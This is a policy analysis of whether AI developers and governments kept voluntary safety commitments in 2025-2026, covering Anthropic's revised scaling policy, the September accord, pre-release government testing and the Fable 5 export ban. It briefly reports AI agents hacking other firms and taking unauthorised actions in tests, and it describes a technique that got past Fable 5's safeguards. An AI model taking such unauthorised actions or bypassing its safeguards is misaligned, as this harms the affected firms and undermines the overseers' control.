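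Other developers had similar records. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, said that the campaign had picked Google because DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, is based in London. OpenAI took 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google had taken, and said that it had tested the tool rigorously. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still not published a safety report when the letter came out. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, because the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own reasoning models outperformed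 GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

### Does rewriting a promise count as breaking it?

The Seoul text also provides that companies' approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies announce the change and give reasons. Taken literally, this covers even the promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain.

Anthropic made the most prominent change of this kind in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had tied the safeguards a model needed to its capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in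 that event.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, no longer contained that commitment. Semafor described the change as a move from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic would now publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company had released one first.

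Anthropic said competition was a reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The company also argued that no single developer could contain the highest levels of risk. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. That same week, the Pentagon was threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract unless it allowed unrestricted military use of its models. That dispute concerned different restrictions, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason for the change.

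Anthropic arguably broke no pledge. The policy was its own document, it had revised the policy several times before, and it announced the change with reasons, as the Seoul text requires. If one careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, the public may also end up worse off. Thezvi credits Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that the change makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other.

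Suppose a company promises that a government institute will test its next model before release, then withdraws the promise a week before the launch. The company has not technically broken its promise, but the institute still doesn't get to test the model. A contract would prevent this because one party can't usually change the terms alone, whereas a company can withdraw a pledge without anyone's consent.

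It makes sense for a government deciding how far to rely on a promise to count a withdrawal as a failure if the company withdrew because keeping the promise had become burdensome. By Anthropic's own account, its change fits that description. Pressure from rivals was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when rivals are close behind. If Anthropic had made its original promise conditional on what competitors did, the promise would have been less impressive, but the company might have been able to keep it.

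Anthropic lists three later versions of the new policy, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, with effective dates between 2 April and 26 May 2026. The company has also met at least one of its replacement goals, which was to build an in-house method by January 2027 that found ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all of its bug bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had said that it was only moderately confident of solving this research problem. However, Anthropic itself chose the goal, compared the results and declared the goal met.

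On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier. That promise also covered the training of models, while this pause concerns their general release. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic held its models back willingly in November, and its old promise played no part in the decision.

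OpenAI also held back a model, saying on 28 September that it would not release Astra 6.1 as planned because the model did not meet its safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The Seoul commitments require this when a company can't bring a risk below its threshold. The delay presumably put OpenAI at a disadvantage, so it is one of the better pieces of evidence that a company will keep a promise when doing so is against its interests. But OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious, since it made the announcement a day before a White House meeting on AI, while the industry was under scrutiny for agents that had hacked into other firms.

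### What the September 2026 accord added

The accord that six technology leaders signed with President Trump at that meeting, on 29 September, was shorter and less specific than the Seoul commitments. It is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary. Most of the text describes the four layers: the company's own controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

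AI Central complains that the accord uses "should" throughout, and saying that a company "should" hire an auditor is advice rather than a promise. However, the closing passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The six companies therefore did promise to take the four steps, though not by any particular date. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out, the accord also does not specify who chooses the auditors, what standards they apply or what happens to a company that does nothing.

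The signatories described the accord in modest terms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only their own. Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a step away from the June order on government review of new models and toward what Trump called self-policing.

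AI Central goes further, arguing that every signatory already operated all four layers, so the accord required only an afternoon of their time. Amodei and OpenAI had spent September asking for stronger, binding oversight, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the companies. On this view, the companies gained rules that suited them and that Congress might later impose on smaller competitors without the staff to comply.

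The scores for the 2023 pledges give some support for this. Five of the accord's six signatories, all but xAI, had also signed those pledges, and all five had documented both internal and external red-teaming by the end of 2024. But red-teaming is narrower than the audit in the accord. A red team tries to make a model misbehave and reports what happened, while the auditor is supposed to find out whether the company's own monitoring would have noticed. Safety teams and outside tests were clearly not new in September 2026, but the audit of a company's controls probably was, at least for some of the six.

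The schedule agreed after the accord supports that reading. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Setting a date for the team and the auditor would have had little point if all six companies already had them. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that day to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment.

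### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had meanwhile given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

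These arrangements go well beyond what companies did under the earlier pledges. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish, and an evaluator who tests a finished model learns little about how its developer made decisions. Someone working inside the company may be able to see whether it ran the tests it described, or whether managers ignored a result before a launch. How useful the resulting report is to readers depends heavily on what the company redacts. Readers don't need passwords or the details of security flaws, but if the company removes the one paragraph showing that it missed its own threshold, they may never know unless the evaluators can say publicly that the cut was significant. A delay could matter almost as much if the report came out after the model was released.

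The accord may deserve only part of the credit, because Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators in September, before signing it. Anthropic and OpenAI may count these evaluators toward the third layer, since the accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, but the December milestone specifies an auditor. As of 5 December, none of the dates had arrived, so it was too early to say whether any of the six would miss one.

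## Do developers give governments early access when testing delays a release?

Britain obtained the first prominent promise of early access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. The UK's new AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, would do much of the testing. In the looser published statement, governments and companies recognised that both had a role in testing models before and after release, but no company promised to hand over a particular model or to wait for the results.

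In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know more about the British institute's tests, including how long they would take and what feedback the institute would give. By April, according to Politico, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to separate hurdles in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic later gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June.

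In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving the institute access. This is harder to excuse than a slow start when the wording is vague and the testing body is only a few months old. By March 2025, the institute had been testing models for more than a year and had already worked with Google.

### The US testing agreements

The American memoranda of August 2024 were clearer about timing, with developers promising access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect Trump administration priorities, according to MeriTalk. The current agreements, including those signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, allow evaluators from across the government to take part in testing, which can happen in classified environments, according to NIST. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore be showing it to security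 officials as well as scientists who write standards.

The more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by then are good evidence that companies provide access. Some of the models were still unreleased, so some of the access came early. But NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release, how long they lasted or whether any of them delayed a launch. A company can give testers access to a model while its engineers finish the product, in which case testing may not delay the release.

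The public soon had less information about the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the May announcement from its website within six days. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Deleting an announcement makes it harder to hold anyone to an agreement, though it doesn't cancel the agreement. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

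Developers have less reason to cooperate with a weak agency, because it has less expertise to offer in return and less standing to complain if they share a model late. OpenAI, at least, seems to want a stronger agency, since it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### What the June 2026 order asked for

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to set up a separate review process. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The final version, published in the Federal Register, sets out a four-step process.

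1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations such as finding flaws in software. They also set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above it and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
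3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public release comes later, though news reports often described the period as ending at public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed a three-day review would still comply.

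The White House was even more emphatic on social media than in the order's clause against mandatory licensing, writing "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Within the month, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. The offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, cited security concerns. OpenAI had already been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*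 (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees officials were approving access "customer by customer".

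In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". He wrote in a memo to staff that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. He had also told employees that accepting it offered the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

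The request therefore delayed the general release by at least 12 days. Altman had publicly stated OpenAI's original plan, so this delay, unlike most compliance with AI promises, can't be explained as something the company would have done anyway. OpenAI gave up sales and attention during that time, in an industry where a developer can lose its lead in a month.

The delay could have hurt OpenAI more, though. When the preview began, Anthropic's rival model Fable 5 was offline because of a June order that the government did not lift until 30 June, so for the first few days customers waiting for GPT-5.6 could not switch to Fable. OpenAI also expected to add more companies within a week and to launch broadly soon afterwards. Since OpenAI expected only a short delay, the episode can't show whether it would have waited three months while a competitor took its customers.

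OpenAI also let the government approve its customers, which it had never promised to do. Its memorandum with CAISI covered access for testing, and the June order described a scheme that officials had not yet designed. The GPT-5.6 case is strong evidence that a developer will delay a launch when the White House asks, but weaker evidence that it would do so because of an earlier promise.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

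Officials finished the framework on time, at the end of July, and presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to it, but the White House decided not to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and other outlets. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it apparently doesn't define either condition clearly. It leaves out open models, although officials told the companies they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials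 from several parts of the government carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Two of the reported terms could delay developers more than the order suggested. The first limits employees' access to a model while the government examines it. Companies use unreleased models for their own work, so a month without the newest one could slow development of the next as well as postpone sales. The second is that officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, since a developer may change an early version a great deal before release. But any serious problem will then turn up just before launch, when fixing it is most likely to cause a delay.

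The framework may also affect developers' promises to other governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could break its commitment to the British institute by following the framework.

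Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and related records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. It also cited an unnamed White House official who had told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also called for publication.

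On 30 October the government refused to release any of its 30 records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which total 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release.

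The government now argues that publishing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Some secrecy is reasonable. Adversaries would learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The partners' names come from confidential customer lists that the companies gave the government, so developers also give up some commercial secrecy by taking part. Neither reason explains why the public can't know how long a review lasts or what happens if a developer refuses.

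### Has any developer refused a review?

No developer has publicly refused an American review. The clearest failure to provide early access is still Google's with the British institute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave the institute access late without ever announcing a refusal, much as the repeated-game model would predict for a company under pressure to release. Few people notice late access unless someone asks about it, as reporters and parliamentarians did in Google's case.

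Shortened reviews are even harder to find. Suppose a company gives officials a model on Monday and releases it to partners on Friday. The officials might have finished their tests, or they might have wanted another three weeks. An outsider couldn't tell which without the framework's text, or at least a list of reviews with their dates. An agency that relies on goodwill may also keep quiet about a short review, because a public complaint could make the next one even shorter.

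Several developers have also never had to choose between giving early access and releasing on time. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Developers of open models fall outside it too, although a review would matter most for them because they can't recall a model after release. The lack of refusals is therefore evidence about only a handful of companies, all of which have a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington.

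### A voluntary scheme or a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order against Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system in practice. It concedes that no single step by the administration created this system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", so the charge is not just partisan.

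The government's case rests on the text of the order and the companies' own statements. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic. The order also provides for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together, so the 28 messages may only show the scheme working as designed.

OpenAI's claim that its decision was voluntary is weak evidence, because the company had good reason to say so even if it wasn't true. The claim made OpenAI look cooperative, and complaining about coercion might have annoyed the officials whose approval it was waiting for.

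No licensing law made it illegal for OpenAI to go ahead with the open launch without permission. But Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, according to a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Two weeks earlier, the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that took its models offline worldwide, so OpenAI could hardly have ruled out similar treatment if it had gone ahead.

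The critics are right about how the process worked for GPT-5.6. The government decided which customers could have the model, and OpenAI waited for approval before releasing it to everyone else. In some ways this is worse for a developer than a licence. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, give officials a deadline and let a rejected applicant appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, and the June order denies developers any right to sue over it.

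It is less certain that the same has been true since August. The messages about trusted partners show that officials were still clearing recipients in mid-September, but they don't show whether a developer could have added a customer the officials had rejected. The companies may have negotiated better terms at the August meeting, or the framework may have made what happened in June routine. The administration could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the seven-page framework.

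### Why compliance under threat says little

Companies were cooperating partly out of fear even before the June order. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Such a threat makes it harder to predict what a developer will do once the threat is gone, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

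Suppose that 50 of 100 developers would accept a delay because they had promised to, and the other 50 would accept one only under pressure. If the government makes a serious threat, perhaps 45 of the reluctant developers give in, so 95 comply. The chance that a complying developer would have kept its promise without the threat is then 50 in 95, or about 53 percent. That is only slightly higher than the 50 percent chance for any developer in the group, so compliance under threat is very weak evidence that a developer would have complied without it.

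If there is no threat and only five of the reluctant developers comply, perhaps because they had little to lose that month, then 50 of the 55 that comply are keeping their word, or about 91 percent. The developers that comply do the same thing in both cases, but their compliance is far better evidence of reliability when there is no threat. The more effective a threat is, the less we can learn from compliance with it. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many reluctant developers give in.

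OpenAI's decision in June belongs with the first case. OpenAI may well have been willing to wait, since it had shown the model to officials for a month and was asking only for a quick route to a broad launch. But a company that didn't care about its commitments would probably have done the same after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

That April, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. If Axios is right that the request to OpenAI was the first of its kind, Anthropic did this without the government asking. A developer will therefore sometimes hold back a valuable product without being threatened. But Anthropic chose the partners and the timing itself, and it would have given up control of both if it had waited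 for a government's testers to finish.

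## Is promised access to a model withdrawn when it becomes inconvenient?

Governments and developers can quickly withdraw access to a hosted model, and both did so in 2026. In June the US government cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models three days after their release, but few of those users had been promised access. The clearest commitment was Anthropic's offer of access to the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The company fulfilled it more than three months late, with a model it had already replaced.

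### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

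That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

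Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

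The department sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to restrict a chip exporter's dealings with particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

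Lutnick lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

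### How serious was the flaw?

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's reasons came out bit by bit. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was involved in the company's contacts with the government before the order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could misuse advanced models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and that the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as the company fixed it.

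Anthropic objected that the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It also said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process.

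Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, including some from other developers, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. It also said that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, although it would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Sacks's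 complaint therefore has some merit, because a fix was available.

The order was probably out of proportion to the flaw. Barring foreigners worldwide from a model is a very broad way to keep it from Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and a deadline for the new classifier might have achieved as much.

The United States had not promised foreign users continued access, but it did depart from a position that businesses had relied on. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the department's website after the order. An agency can change the reading of its rules that it gives in an advisory opinion, but a Canadian company that built its business on Fable 5 could reasonably have taken the opinions to mean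 that an export ban wouldn't cut it off. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

Ordinary contracts offered customers limited help. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that an 18-day interruption is longer than the brief outages for which a provider typically gives credits, but shorter than the long ones that might let a customer terminate the agreement.

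### What Anthropic promised in return

Anthropic gave the government three undertakings, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June. As Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported, the company agreed to:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
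- inform the government of any malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

The exact terms were not disclosed, but Anthropic published a fuller list of its own commitments that day. The company said it would let designated government partners test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, and assign engineers to help. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publishing them, and supply computing power for government research. The promise of early access covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model meets that description.

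The new classifier is the best evidence on security risks, although Anthropic built it while the ban was still in force, when it had strong reason to hurry. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was forming a team to monitor reports around the clock.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September was the first known test of its promise of early access. The Financial Times reported that US bodies had access before the release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept the promise, but it had been giving US agencies models to test for nearly two years and may well have done the same without the promise.

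Outsiders can't judge whether the promise to report malicious activity is kept, because the reports go to officials. The government was at least satisfied enough to let Anthropic keep releasing models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 became generally available the same day Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners.

Anthropic made these promises under an explicit threat, but the threat's wording weakens the incentive to keep them. Lutnick could reimpose the controls because "circumstances change", even if Anthropic had done everything it promised. Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. A penalty encourages a company to keep its word only if breaking it makes the penalty more likely. To use invented figures, suppose Anthropic expects a 30 percent chance of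 new controls if it breaks a commitment and a 20 percent chance if it keeps them all. Keeping its word then lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points, instead of the 30 it would if officials acted only on breaches. An unpredictable threat may also make a company more careful about anything that could annoy officials, but that is different from keeping specific promises.

### The EU's three-month wait

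Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) dates the offer to early June and says the EU lost its access days later because of the export ban. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the ban cut ENISA off.

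ENISA probably lost the prospect of access rather than access it already had. Business Standard's later report describes months of wrangling, starting with the May proposal, over what kind of access the agency would get. On 1 July, a day after the controls ended, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was still looking forward to "intensifying" discussions about gaining access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Regnier said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

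Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Mythos 5.1 had come out nine days earlier, and ENISA would not get it.

The export ban covered only 18 days of the roughly 15-week wait. For the last ten weeks, Anthropic needed no licence to give ENISA the model. But on 30 June the company said it was still coordinating with the US government on which international partners could have Mythos 5. The government may therefore have kept an informal say after the legal requirement ended, although the disagreement over terms could also explain much of the delay.

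Anthropic fulfilled its offer to the EU late and only in part, but it did not break a firm promise, because the two sides had not settled the terms when the ban came. The delay was still harmful to an agency that defends computer systems, since a tool for finding flaws is most useful before attackers have a similar one.

### Which Mythos did Britain get?

Accounts of British access to Mythos conflict partly because three models share that name. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, released Mythos 5 in June and followed it with Mythos 5.1 in September. ITPro reports that the UK AI Security Institute had access to Mythos 5 in April, two months before that model's release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* correctly identifies the April model as Mythos Preview. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model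 to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic says the institute then helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. In August the institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. ITPro links those findings to Mythos 5, which suggests the institute had that model by then. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before the September release.

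Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launch, a clear break from its recent practice. Google had earlier done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although TNW, citing the Financial Times, called Anthropic's decision the first time a developer had withheld a major model in this way.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. US bodies tested the model, so a lack of time for any outside testing can't have been the reason. British officials reportedly fear that American companies are becoming protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology.

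The British government's reply is some evidence against a general policy of withholding unreleased models from Britain. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. OpenAI is very unlikely to have shared the model if Washington had told every developer to stop sharing such models with Britain. Washington might still have had particular concerns about Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards than a public model.

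Anthropic doesn't appear to have broken a specific promise here either. The Bletchley statement did not promise Britain any particular model. The institute relied on an established practice, which Anthropic could abandon without breaking its word. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

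### Why some American users lost access and others kept it

Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos 5 after the ban, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Lutnick had barred only foreign nationals, so the agency may have lost access as a side effect of the general shutdown or because of the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic. No public document had promised the NSA uninterrupted service.

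In April, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns, but they also worried that Anthropic had too little computing capacity and that extra users would leave less for the government. The companies did not yet have access, so none was withdrawn, but the case shows that a government may block others' access for its own convenience as well as for security.

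Some early testers kept access to Mythos Preview throughout the ban. Two of the roughly 200 organisations with access, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, confirmed that they still had it. The most likely reason is that Lutnick had named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the preview. If so, Dragos and Cisco kept their access because of the order's wording, and their case is not evidence that Anthropic or the government would have honoured a promise to them under pressure.

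### The G7 and "trusted partners"

Allied governments responded to the ban by asking for an exemption. Representatives of several G7 countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick on 15 June, at a dinner opening the group's summit in Evian, France. The scheme would have given allied countries, or particular companies, access to the most advanced American models. According to TNW's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*, the representatives argued that it would help G7 members defend themselves against cyberattacks from rivals, above all China.

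The allies left the summit without an agreement on their proposal, so the United States had made no promise that it could break. European leaders also met President Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI companies there, but they did not discuss the ban and nothing conclusive emerged, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The trusted organisations that Lutnick approved on 26 June were all American. After the controls ended, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, was still urging Washington to include trusted partners in such decisions.

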